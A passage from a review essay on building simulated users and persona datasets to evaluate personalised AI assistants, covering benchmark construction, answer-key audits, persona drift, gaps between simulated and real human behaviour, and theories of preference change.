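Every few conversations, the assistant updates its profile of the user with the rule described earlier. Updating after every three conversations worked best. A model judge rated the resulting profile 6.07 out of 10 for similarity to the hidden one, compared with 5.88 for updates after every conversation and 5.23 for updates after every five. The pipeline never changes Brandon, so the assistant is learning a fixed profile, although Wang and colleagues present the task as keeping up with users who change.

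The judge also rated how well the assistant's first replies suited the user. An assistant with no profile scored 7.35 out of 10, one that learned the profile scored 7.63, and one with the true profile scored 7.78. Having the true profile therefore added less than half a point. The judge's instructions reserve a score of 5 for replies that show no clear understanding of the user, so the assistant with no profile should have scored about 5. Either the rewritten requests still contained clues about the user or the judge was too generous.

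### Where the people come from

Instead of recruiting volunteers, many builders start from PersonaHub, a public collection of short personas. A language model generated these personas by reading passages of text and imagining who might have written each one. A typical entry describes a middle-aged man in Germany who likes chess and sharing his knowledge online. The collection gives builders a lot of variety with little effort, but an entry like this leaves out almost everything about the man's life.

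Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaBench*, fill in missing details by placing each person in a community. (This benchmark is separate from Wang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.) They give GPT-4o three PersonaHub entries and have it decide how the three people might know each other, then add friends, relatives and colleagues. In one community, a historian of war crimes has a daughter who studies international relations and a friend who is a librarian. The model first writes the details that depend on other people, so that colleagues work for the same company, and then completes each profile. The test set has 15 characters from five such communities.

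Other collections start from population statistics. Castricato and colleagues built personas from US census data in 2024, which helps to get the mix of ages and occupations right, but a census does not record how people sleep. In *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days*, Yun, Yang and colleagues (2025) built simulated users to test health coaches, and based more of each profile on measurements of real people. For a sleep coach, they used data from 68 people who had worn smartwatches, including how long each person slept, how much this varied, and their personality test scores. A language model then invented each user's main sleep problem, goals and obstacles to fit the data.

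To create 200 simulated users for a diabetes coach, Yun and colleagues drew on a health study that included 345 people with type 2 diabetes. For each user, they chose an obstacle to healthy living in proportion to how often its category occurred in the study, picked a real participant with matching symptoms, and had a model write a backstory. They also made users from demographics alone and looked at which obstacles the coach identified in conversation with them. Compared with published research on patients, these demographics-only users had too many problems of physical capability and conscious motivation, and too few caused by other people or circumstances. Tests that used only these users would include too few patients who know what to do but whose circumstances prevent them from doing it.

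Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had to correct a different bias in *PersonaFactory*. When they let models choose occupations to suit a region, the most common jobs for Swiss personas were watchmaker and software engineer. So they drew homes from 177 countries and 599 regions within them, and drew occupations from a list of 575 regardless of where the persona lived. This removes the stereotype, but also any real link between where people live and what they do. Three models wrote the profiles and a fourth checked them, keeping about 95%. The resulting bank has 743,010 personas. Each profile includes an example message and the person's typing habits, such as capital letters, emoji and typos.

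### How the conversations are written

The most controlled method is to write an outline first. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Know Me, Respond to Me*, used it for PersonaMem, a test of whether assistants can keep track of a user over many conversations. GPT-4o expands a PersonaHub entry into a timeline of dated life events, then adds likes, dislikes and related events for each of 15 topics, from therapy to home decoration. Some preferences change along the way, with a recorded reason. The researchers divide the timeline into segments, and the model writes each one as a conversation of 15 to 30 turns. It must cite the event behind each turn before writing it, and afterwards it checks for events it left out. The researchers then remove the citations and join 10, 20 or 60 conversations into one history. The longest histories contain about a million tokens (words and word fragments).

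This costs about $2 per persona and topic. PersonaMem has 20 personas, over 180 histories and about 6,000 questions. With the outline, each preference is likely to appear in the text at roughly the right date, which might not happen if the simulator improvised freely. However, the same model writes both sides of the dialogue, so the assistant never misunderstands the user by accident. The prompt also requires the user to mention the events one by one in detail, so these users volunteer much more about themselves than most people would.

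Another method is to have two models talk to each other. The best-known example is the LoCoMo dataset, which Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). Two agents, each with a persona and a graph of dated life events, chat over many sessions, and human annotators then check and edit the conversations. The agents talk as acquaintances rather than as a user and an assistant, but researchers regularly use LoCoMo to test assistants' memory. Its size varies from paper to paper. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations of about 300 turns, whereas *AMA* (2026) describes ten, averaging 27.2 sessions of 21.6 turns, or nearly 600 turns each. *ContextFact* (2026) still used the set of ten in November 2026. Excluding trick questions, that set has 1,540 questions, 841 of which ask for a single fact.

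AI Persona and the health-coaching work also have two models talk to each other, but one of them is the assistant under test. The main attraction of live simulation is that it can test whether the assistant asks the user sensible questions. A finished transcript can't test that, though it can test what the assistant remembers.

Doan and colleagues start from existing conversations. About 58% come from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, and the rest from two synthetic collections. The pipeline assigns a persona to each conversation and rewrites the user's messages in that persona's style, with an instruction to keep the request the same. For nearly half of the final dataset, it picks the persona at random and, if necessary, translates the conversation into the persona's language. A model given the persona then writes new replies for the assistant. If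 another user message follows, a judge checks that the new reply could plausibly lead to it. The finished data does not include the profile, so an assistant trained on the data has to pick up the user's style from the messages. After a final check, 1,237,976 conversations in 85 languages remained.

This gives PersonaFactory many requests that real people chose to make, which the other datasets lack. Balog and Zhai argued that the overall mix of training data should match that of real users, and real requests are a good start. But 46% of the conversations have only one user message, and there are fewer than two conversations per persona in the bank. The dataset could therefore teach an assistant how people's writing differs, but not how to remember one user over six months.

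### Stated and implied preferences

A simulated user can state a preference or only give signs of it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe PrefEval, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request, which they wrote with help from language models. They presented each preference in three forms. In the first, the user states it directly, for example "I don't like jazz." In the second, the assistant offers several options, and the user reveals the preference by accepting some and rejecting others. In the third, a user with a randomly assigned persona has a conversation of four to eight turns on another subject and reveals the preference in passing, in one sentence.

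A generic answer to the later request would probably be wrong. For example, the user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans, where an assistant would usually suggest jazz clubs. Zhao and colleagues separate the preference from the request with up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversations between real people and chatbots. PrefEval therefore needs no detailed user. Most of its text is real, and the synthetic part is only long enough to convey one preference.

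Real users rarely tell a chatbot their preferences outright, so the conversations in *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the successor to PersonaMem, reveal them indirectly. GPT-5 turns each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user wants help with something else. For example, a user might ask the assistant to polish an email that happens to reveal what they like to eat. Some conversations contain other people's messages or hypothetical examples, which the assistant should not mistake for facts about the user. PersonaMem-v2 has 1,000 personas, more than 20,000 preferences and 25,000 questions, of which 5,000 are for testing and the rest for training and validation.

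Researchers do not always get subtle dialogue when they ask for it. Tan and colleagues encourage GPT-4o to avoid direct statements, but in their example, the historian has to reveal that he likes the film composer Hans Zimmer and tells his friend that Zimmer's work is incredible.

| Dataset | Made by | People | Conversations | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaBench | Wang and colleagues | 200, modelled on volunteers | Simulator talks to the assistant | A simulator's verdict, with a reference response |
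| LoCoMo | Maharana and colleagues | Pairs of personas with life events | Two agents talk; ten conversations in common use | 1,540 answers, mostly facts |
| PersonaMem | Jiang and colleagues | 20, from PersonaHub | Written from a dated outline | One of four options, about 6,000 questions |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Jiang and colleagues | 1,000, from PersonaHub | Everyday tasks that imply a preference | One of four options, or a free answer that fits the preference |
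| PrefEval | Zhao and colleagues | No full profiles; 1,000 preferences | Short exchanges among unrelated real chats | An answer that respects the preference |
| PersonaBench | Tan and colleagues | 15 test characters | Chats with friends and an AI, and purchase records | 582 answers from hidden profiles |
| PersonaFactory | Doan and colleagues | 743,010 | 1,237,976 rewritten conversations | No preference label; checks on whether the request survived |

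### Labels that are true by construction

In most of these datasets, the label is set before the conversation is generated. This works well for a plain fact, such as which film composer the historian likes.

The method is less reliable when the question calls for judgement. In one PersonaMem example, a user prefers a yoga class because it has a fixed weekly schedule, and later mentions having had no time to cook. In the answer key, the assistant observes that the user seems to love routine and suggests weekly deliveries of bento boxes. GPT-4o wrote the preference and the reason for it, the later remark, and the reply that counts as correct. The profile says that the user likes a fixed schedule for yoga, but GPT-4o assumed that the user would also like one for lunch, and many people who like regular yoga classes would rather choose their meals as they go. An assistant that made another sensible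 suggestion would still be marked wrong.

In another example, a user who has switched from Italian to Mediterranean food says they went to an Italian restaurant yesterday. In the correct reply, the assistant expresses mild surprise because it thought they now preferred Mediterranean food. Some users would be pleased that the assistant remembered, and others would feel that it was checking up on them. A real user could say how they felt, but the answer key is based only on GPT-4o's opinion.

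Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, took about 66,000 requests and had GPT-4 Turbo generate three sets of preferences for each. One set for a programming question calls for an answer that includes code, assumes basic knowledge and gives several ways to solve the problem. The same model then wrote a "gold" answer for each set. To make a preference pair, the researchers treated the answer written for one set as preferred and an answer written for another set as rejected. The rejected answer may be a good one for someone with different preferences. This is an efficient way to teach a model that people differ, but the differences it learns are the ones GPT-4 Turbo generated.

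A label can also be true of the profile but missing from the conversation. Tan and colleagues gave four OpenAI models exactly the documents that contained the answers, so no search was needed, but the models found only 43% to 50% of the correct items. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that some information is very implicit. A careful human reader may miss some of it too, in which case the label is true but the question is unfair. The models were old and newer ones would probably do better, but a better score would not show how many of the remaining failures were the models' fault.

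Builders also choose labels to prevent guessing. In PersonaMem, GPT-4o lists 20 hobbies for a topic and randomly assigns ten to the user's likes and ten to the dislikes, so a persona's job or age should be a poor guide to the answers. Both versions of PersonaMem also drop questions that a model can answer correctly without seeing the conversations. Only about 30% of the questions generated for PersonaMem-v2 passed all its filters. This filtering is reasonable in a test of memory, but many real preferences are easy to guess, and a test that leaves them out can't measure how often an assistant would please its actual users.

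The second version also sorts preferences by whether they fit a stereotype of the persona. The tested models were right 48.9% of the time on preferences that fit the stereotype, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on those that went against it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what is typical of a group instead of what the individual has revealed. The comparison depends on what GPT-5 classes as a stereotype, since GPT-5 wrote the preferences and confirmed each one's category by guessing the persona from the preference alone. GPT-5 also did all the validation, and three copies of a closely related model marked the free-form answers. This could favour OpenAI's own models, though the GPT-5 models in the test reached only 40% to 55%.

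Some tests have no answer key and use the simulated user's own rating instead. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaEval*, had 50 simulated users try each of several applications, including film and medical chatbots, and fill in a satisfaction form. This avoids deciding in advance what each person should want, but the ratings still come from a model, and the researchers leave comparison with real users to future work.

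### What people found when they checked

For PersonaMem, three volunteers from the researchers' own institutions checked 90 questions. They judged 97.8% of the labelled answers correct and 90.0% better than all the alternatives. All 90 questions concerned the same persona, which saved the volunteers a lot of reading but left the other 19 personas unchecked. The volunteers agreed only moderately about which answer was best (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more closely about whether the answer was correct (0.88). This fits the yoga example, where the facts are clear but the best response is a matter of opinion. The volunteers could also see the notes behind each question, so they were checking that the label followed from the notes.

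Zhao and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by the model that judges answers in PrefEval and found 5% of them wrong. Lee and colleagues had people review the 945 items in their test set and removed 24 as substandard.

Human editing does not guarantee a correct answer key, as LoCoMo shows. *We audited LoCoMo*, a Substack post by penfieldlabs (2026), reports errors in 99 of LoCoMo's 1,540 answers (6.4%), including some facts that appear to have been made up. By that count, an assistant that answered every question correctly could lose about six points. The post also reports that the judge model accepted up to 63% of answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. Small differences between memory systems' scores on LoCoMo may therefore mean very little.

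Yun and colleagues asked three experts to check whether the simulated users behaved as their profiles required in 25 conversations with the diabetes coach. The experts judged the users consistent in 92% of the conversations and saw the intended obstacle in all of them. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of conversations, reviewers chose the user with a full health profile over the one made from demographics as the better portrayal of the correct obstacle 70% of the time. They did not find the full-profile users more informative, and if anything slightly preferred the demographic users on this point. The experts could confirm that a user had shown the assigned obstacle, but the real participants behind the profiles never saw the conversations, so they could not judge whether the simulated users resembled them.

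In PersonaFactory, the closest thing to a label is the claim that a rewritten message still makes the original request. A model judge rated 96.6% of rewrites as preserving the user's intent. Under a stricter check that counts added or missing details, only about three in four messages made exactly the same request. In a small study, Doan and colleagues also had 11 experts rate conversations in nine languages. The experts took 59% of the rewritten messages for human writing and could tell them from real messages only 55% of the time. Model judges classified 83% to 89% of the rewrites as human. A classifier trained for the purpose could tell the rewrites from the originals, so differences remain that neither the experts nor the model judges reliably noticed.

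## What a persona prompt controls and what it leaves to the model

The model that plays the user receives the profile only as text, and some of the detail can be lost in the conversion. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026) describes each simulated customer with 23 values. Six are facts such as country and age bracket, twelve are traits such as patience and assertiveness, and five are emotions such as frustration. Each trait is a number from 0 to 1. The program takes each trait's starting value from one of eight ready-made profiles, such as "tech-savvy" or "error-prone", and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 so that customers with the same profile differ a little.

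The model receives a written description of each trait instead of its numerical score. The program sorts each score into a low (below 0.35), medium (0.35 up to 0.70) or high (0.70 and above) band, then adds that band's hand-written description to the prompt. High assertiveness, for example, becomes "Direct, demanding, knows what they want, may be blunt". Two customers with patience scores of 0.36 and 0.69 therefore get the same text, while one with a score of 0.34 gets different text. The noise moves only 14.7% of traits into another band. For the rest, it changes the recorded number but not the description. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge this loss of detail and are considering finer bands.

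A persona changes the probability of each word the model generates. For example, describing a customer as apologetic makes "sorry to bother you" more likely. The assistant's last message and the model's training also affect these probabilities, and either can outweigh the persona. The model fills in whatever the persona doesn't specify.

Even this coarse method clearly affects the results. In 49,331 simulated conversations, an assistant achieved the user's goal 67.0% of the time with the easiest persona, who was knowledgeable and cooperative, and 51.2% of the time with a budget-conscious one. The simulated emotions also affect behaviour. In a dispute over a charge, the program raises frustration by 0.25 and lowers trust by 0.20, and the same "power user" pushed back in 23% more turns than at a checkout. Such differences help identify which customers an assistant handles badly. However, nobody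 checked whether the simulated customers' messages were realistic, so the 15.8-point gap shows that the model responds to the descriptions but not that it responds by the right amount.

### Simulated users who give in

A persona can change how a simulated user talks without changing what it does. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models acted in line with their personas, using 2,460 tasks that covered 867 traits. Each model received a full profile with hundreds of attributes, then an everyday task that depended on one or more of them without mentioning them. For example, a model playing a vegan had to choose dinner. The tasks took place in a questionnaire, a chat, a website or a desktop program. In the questionnaire, the model had to pick a plant-based dish three times from menus that were half meat, so random choices would pass 12.5% of the time. In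 the chat, an assistant kept suggesting animal products, with questions such as "just one salmon night?" Code scored about four-fifths of the results, for instance by checking the shopping basket, and a language model judged the rest.

The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, fully followed the persona in 84.7% of tasks, and the worst, DeepSeek V4 Flash, in 50.5%. The results varied a lot by trait and setting. These are the median percentages across models:

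| Trait | Questionnaire | Chat | Website | Desktop program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 81.2 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 73.0 |
| Media | 85.1 | 49.0 | 63.8 | 69.0 |
| Sports | 66.7 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 48.4 |
| Values | 86.2 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 73.5 |
| Attitude to risk | 75.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 |
| Health habits | 100.0 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The simulated users often gave up their tastes in food, media and sports when an assistant suggested something else, but they mostly kept their values and their attitude to risk. They also tended to keep their health habits, though the figures come from as few as 23 trials per model. The vegan task is classed under health habits rather than food, which may help explain the difference. A vegan has a clearer reason to refuse salmon than someone who prefers Thai food has to refuse an Italian restaurant.

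Researchers call it persona drift when a model moves away from its persona during a conversation. The chat results are evidence of drift under pressure, but they don't show whether a simulated user would also drift in a long, friendly conversation where nobody tried to change its mind. Huang and colleagues say their comparisons don't show that the length of the interaction caused the drift. They also didn't test people. A real user with a mild preference for one kind of film may well accept another after a few suggestions, but the benchmark counts the same change in a simulated user as a failure.

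Models also varied widely around the median. Claude Opus 5.5 followed food preferences in 89.9% of questionnaire trials and 90.5% of chat trials, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and cheap model, fell from 69.6% to 34.8%. Differences between the tasks may explain part of that fall, but GPT-5.6 Luna also did 15.7 points worse in chat than in the questionnaire when Huang and colleagues compared six OpenAI models on 140 scenarios that existed in all four settings and tested one trait each. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six, did equally well in both. A builder who can afford a leading model can therefore avoid much of this problem.

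A model that does well on average may not follow a persona consistently across settings. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the matched scenarios in each setting, but only 64.3% in all four. Its pass-or-fail result changed between the questionnaire and the chat in 27 of the 140 scenarios. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. When two other OpenAI models ran the same tasks three times, pairs of runs agreed only 74% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. But some failures are hard to attribute to chance. For example, when playing a person who distrusts social media, both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 set up that person's new device with photo-sharing and public feed apps.

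GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1% of the tasks that test one trait but only 40.8% of those that test several at once, such as producing code in the style of a programmer who writes no comments, indents by two spaces and does little error handling. Huang and colleagues suggest that the traits compete for the model's attention, but also point out that several conditions are harder to meet than one even if the conditions don't affect each other. A model that independently followed each of three traits 72.1% of the time would follow all three 37.5% of the time (0.721³), slightly less than Luna's 40.8%. The figures therefore give little reason to think that a longer persona weakens each trait in it.

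### Traits that appear only in questionnaires

Some traits are harder to simulate than a taste in food. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) examines cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and question an answer that comes to mind quickly. One test question asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, although a hole contains no dirt. A simulated user meant to be unreflective should make such mistakes, because real users make them.

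The researchers gave 473 people two reflection tests of four questions each, two personality questionnaires and two written scenarios. One of the reflection tests was newly assembled, so the models could not have learned from their training data how people answer it. The researchers then ran seven simulations with 471 agents each, using four models. Every persona included the person's demographics, personality scores and a reflection level from 0 to 4.

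The agents reproduced their assigned personality scores well. These scores accounted for 74% to 96% of the variation in the agents' questionnaire answers, depending on the trait and the run. The test is undemanding, because the questionnaires measure the same traits that the prompt describes.

The agents imitated people much less well on the reflection tests. In all four simulations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every agent got every question right, whatever its reflection level and whether the prompt gave traits as numbers or in words. The model made typical human mistakes only when the researchers also told it that plausible wrong answers were the correct way to play the role, and even then in only 10.2% of answers.

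Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro did make such mistakes, but the mistakes were concentrated in too few agents. On the new test, between 49% and 82% of their agents got full marks, compared with 8% of people. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting wrong answer on the older test 33.3% of the time, exactly the rate the researchers estimated for people who had not seen the questions before. Yet only 20% of its agents got two or three questions right out of four, compared with 73% of people. Scores on the two tests had correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 for the models, compared with 0.36 for people. It looks as if the models treated the reflection level as a general instruction to get such questions right or wrong. Real people are less consistent and may see through one trick question but fall for the next.

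In smaller runs with 150 personas, results varied widely with the model and its settings. Claude Fable 5 gave the tempting wrong answer 36.2% of the time, close to the human rate, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave it once in 2,400 answers. Turning off extended thinking, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 17.3% to 2.3%, although one might expect less reasoning to produce more hasty errors. Perhaps a model that can answer correctly needs the extra reasoning to work out what its character would get wrong.

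In the written scenarios, respondents said what they would do about a restaurant booking after conflicting reviews, and about a medicine after a worrying video. The researchers coded the answers for 15 possible behaviours. In every simulation, the agents showed between 8 and 11 of these at least 20 percentage points more often than people did. They consulted official sources and appealed to fairness or loyalty especially often. Agents with a higher reflection level consulted regulators more often in all seven simulations, including those with Claude Sonnet 4.6, as more reflective people do. The persona therefore shifted this behaviour in the same direction as in people, but the model still produced it much too often.

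### Overactive, alike and polite

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used much richer information about each user. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of records from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform that also sells goods. The records cover 2.12 million interactions of 22 kinds, including watching and liking videos, buying things and arguing with customer service. The researchers grouped users by age, activity and interests, and chose the most typical user from each group. A model received a user's profile, earlier behaviour and current situation, and had to predict what the user did next.

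The best of the 11 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100, averaged over six types of task. The task is hard for people too: three people who made the same kind of predictions from the same records scored 56.11 on a smaller sample. The model's score was about four-fifths of theirs. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed some of the gap. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of mistakes the models made, which are more informative than the score.

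The first is overactivity. Real users ignored most of what the platform showed them, and their rate of positive actions, such as likes and purchases, was below 10%. The researchers report that models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement by 40% to 60%. A team that tested a new feature on simulated users like these would probably think it more popular than it was, and would have trouble spotting users who were about to leave.

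Simulated users were also too similar to one another. The researchers described each user by the rates of 19 actions, then divided how much a user's behaviour varied over time by how much it differed from other users' behaviour. This ratio was only 0.29 for real users, so each person was fairly recognisable. For simulated users it was between 0.7 and 0.87, so a simulated user differed from its own earlier behaviour almost as much as from another user's.

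The third bias is excessive politeness. Real customers in service chats were often angry, but the simulated customers were mostly neutral or positive. The true difference may be larger, because the researchers removed hate speech and other harmful content from the real chats.

Designers who use simulated people to choose between layouts run into similar problems. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) repeated 29 design tests that organisations had already run with 2,073 real participants. Each test asked people to choose between versions of a design, such as an app screen, and answer questions about it. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same images and a description of the whole audience, and had it write the answers of 20 participants at a time.

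The simulated choices differed significantly from the real ones in 44% of the 78 tasks, and the most popular option was the same in only 53%. When a featureless persona replaced the detailed description, the choices differed in 46% of tasks, so the detail made no measurable difference. GPT-5.2, a reasoning model, did not do significantly better. Real participants sometimes disliked every option, but the simulated ones never said so openly. They were more likely to praise the visibility of a button that looked the same in every version.

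Kuric and colleagues are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs the platform where the original tests took place, so the company has some interest in showing that real participants are still necessary. The finding about personas is also limited because, when a test was not aimed at a particular group, the researchers filled in the persona with the ages, education and personality types of the general population. The "detailed" description then contained little that was specific to the participants. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of detail is useless for predicting a choice of layout, but a record of the designs each person had liked before could still have helped.

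### Possible causes

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is He Extroverted?* that a simulation can be accurate about everything in the persona and still give the opposite of the person's real answer, because the persona lacks a relevant trait. They took 300 questions from the scripts of *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* whose answers depend on what the character is like, such as whether to form a band with someone. Human annotators knew the characters' age, sex and relationship to the questioner, and listed what else they would need to know, which came to about 3.5 facts per question. On average, only 59% of one annotator's list matched the others' lists, so even people who think carefully about a single question don't agree on what a persona for it should include. Nobody could list in advance everything a persona would need for six months of conversations.

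OmniBehavior gives some idea of how much the missing facts matter. Without a user's history, Qwen3-235B scored 0.52 at distinguishing occasions when the user would act from those when they would not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the history it scored 0.67, and with another user's history 0.49. A profile and a description of the situation were therefore almost useless on their own, and the improvement came from information about that particular person. However, increasing the history from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens brought no consistent improvement. Missing facts also can't explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect scores on the reflection tests, because its prompts included the reflection level.

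Another explanation is averaging. Suppose 60% of an audience prefers layout A and nothing in the personas shows who the other 40% are. The best guess for each person is A, so a model that always makes its best guess will be right about 60% of the individuals but produce an audience in which everybody prefers A. Kuric and colleagues found something close to this when they simulated participants one at a time. The choices became much more uniform and differed significantly from the real ones in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% when the model wrote answers for a group. The group method instead spread choices more evenly than real people did. Its results may look better on average, but it doesn't give a tester individual users with stable tastes.

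Averaging explains why simulated users behave alike, but not why they are too active. If real users respond positively less than 10% of the time, the best guess for almost every video is that the user will do nothing, and a model that always guessed this would be too passive.

The most obvious explanation for simulated users being too active, agreeable and polite is that the models were trained as assistants. An assistant is supposed to be helpful, get things right and recommend reliable sources, and the simulated users did all of these things more than people do. Chen and colleagues attribute the excess of positive emotion to this kind of training, and Weatherhead and colleagues mention it as one possible reason for the perfect test scores. The explanation is plausible, but these studies compared finished models with people, not the same model before and after assistant training. Assistant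 training also can't fully explain the results, because Claude Sonnet 5 made human-like mistakes much more often with extended thinking on than with it off, even though its training was the same in both cases.

### Prompts based on theory and on past answers

If the problem is that a model reasons too much like an ideal assistant, the prompt could describe how people actually decide. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tried this with SP-ABCBench, a benchmark of 30 tests based on 15 earlier studies of real people. Some tests measure attitudes, such as how worried people are about data collection. Others measure behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. The rest check whether attitudes, intentions and demographics are related in the same way in simulated users as in real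 people.

The researchers' prompt drew on two theories. Privacy calculus holds that people weigh the benefits of sharing information against the risks, and bounded rationality holds that they make such decisions with limited attention and imperfect reasoning. Across four models, the prompt raised the average score by 2.55 points out of 100. Scores rose by 3.05 points for behaviour and 3.36 for the relationships, but fell by 1.85 for attitudes.

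The agents' explanations suggest why. In one test, the word "benefit" appeared in 13 of 100 explanations with the ordinary prompt and in 61 with the new one. Weighing things up this way seems to suit decisions, but people tend to describe themselves more idealistically in surveys. With the new prompt, one agent went from fully agreeing that it was extremely motivated to keep its accounts safe to the middle of the scale, because it was now balancing safety against convenience. Real people often say they care about privacy and then give their data away, and a single prompt that makes an agent practical about everything won't reproduce the concern they express.

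Even the gain in behaviour is hard to interpret. The score depends on the ratio between two experimental conditions, such as the share of agents who reveal something on the casual website divided by the share who do so on the professional one. A ratio of 1, which means no effect, scores 50 points. Above 1, the score rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches 100, even if the simulated effect is far larger than the one in the original study. A gain of about three points could therefore mean that the simulated effects became more realistic or only that they became larger.

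The benchmark compared four forms of persona: bare demographics, a life story, a description of the person's general attitude to privacy, and a description tailored to each test. Their average scores were all between 58.66 and 59.50, but the best form depended on the purpose. In one test, agents with a general privacy attitude gave false information to a website almost every time, whether or not it linked to a privacy policy. With a tailored description, all 100 agents did so when there was no link and only 21 did when there was one, which is much closer to the original finding that a link makes people more open. For surveys, tailored descriptions were the worst form because they made almost all agents give the same extreme answer.

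A better option is to base the persona on choices a particular person has already made. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NARRIVA. A model reads 80% of a person's survey answers and writes five candidate personas, and another model tries to reproduce those answers from each one. The program keeps the best persona, has a model point out its mistakes, and produces five revised versions, for up to three rounds. The researchers then test the final persona on the answers they held back.

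Predictions from these personas were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than predictions with no personal information, depending on the survey, and reached 87% accuracy. They were about as accurate as predictions from the full list of past answers, though the personas used 80% to 95% less text. So a written persona can hold a lot of useful information about a person. The 87% comes from a survey in which each person answered about 144 similar questions on what a smart speaker may share, which makes the remaining answers easier to predict. The method also did better on clear-cut cases than on matters of taste. It correctly predicted the answers of 50 of 54 people on sharing thermostat data with an entertainment service, but only 41 of 58 on sharing sleeping hours with a fitness service, which some people find useful and others intrusive.

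### How much of the charge holds

With the best models, a persona now affects what a simulated user does as well as how it talks. In more than four out of five cases, these models act on traits that the task never mentions. An ordinary persona prompt is often good enough for a short test of an assistant with users who have clear, fixed characteristics, such as a vegan diet.

Prompting is much worse at controlling degree and variety. A builder can prompt a simulated customer to be less patient but can't reliably set how impatient the customer is. The builder also can't count on a group of simulated users to make mistakes, ignore things and get angry as often as real people do, or to differ from one another as much.

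The formal criticism is that a variable and a rule are missing, but adding a variable alone would not solve these problems. Weatherhead and colleagues recorded a reflection level for every agent and included it in the prompt, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the test questions as if it were not there. Khedar and colleagues' program stores 23 values for each customer, but most small differences in these values never reach the model.

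None of these experiments changed a user's lasting preferences partway through and checked whether later behaviour changed to match, so they don't directly test the missing rule. The chat results do show why the rule would be useful. When a simulated user gives up a favourite food after a few suggestions from the assistant, the tester can't be sure the preference really changed, as with Isabella's interest in English literature, and the right answer in June depends on whether it did.

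## What a model of preference change has to contain

A simulator has to store what the user prefers separately from what the user says, so that a real change of taste can be distinguished from a user only giving in. It also has to include causes that can change the stored preferences, links between preferences that tend to change together, a rule for computing the next preference state, and a separate rule for when the user reveals a preference. Psychologists and economists have studied most of these parts in real people, though they disagree about whether tastes change at all.

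### Whether there is a preference to store

The simplest preference state is a list of settings. For the user who became a chief executive, it might record how she likes questions answered, how long the answers should be and what she eats. This assumes she has a preference on every point before anyone asks.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it, and that the result depends on how the question is asked. In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and people chose each about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet then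 asked a higher price for the riskier one. People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

*The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) presents constructed preferences, the idea that people often form a preference when asked for it, as one of the main themes of three decades of research on decisions. An assistant that asks a user to pick between two sample answers could therefore learn something different from one that asks her to rate how much detail she likes. If a simulator draws the user's replies to both questions from the same stored list of preferences, its users will be more consistent than real ones.

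Slovic applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgery. Economists also eliminated these reversals in markets where people repeated the task, received feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. Someone who has used an assistant every day for months probably knows whether she likes long answers, so a simulator can store that preference as a fixed value. It could mark less familiar matters as undecided until a conversation settles them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people help design agents to represent them on household energy use, a subject on which few people have settled views. He argues that this can make it hard to tell whether an agent is representing a preference or helping to form it.

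### Lasting preferences and passing moods

The chief executive might want direct frameworks at work and Socratic questions on holiday. Her behaviour would then vary from day to day although her preferences stayed the same. Psychologists call a lasting characteristic a trait and a momentary condition a state, a narrower sense of the word than in "preference state". In 2001, William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of momentary states. On this view, an extravert acts in an outgoing way more often than most people but is still quiet at times.

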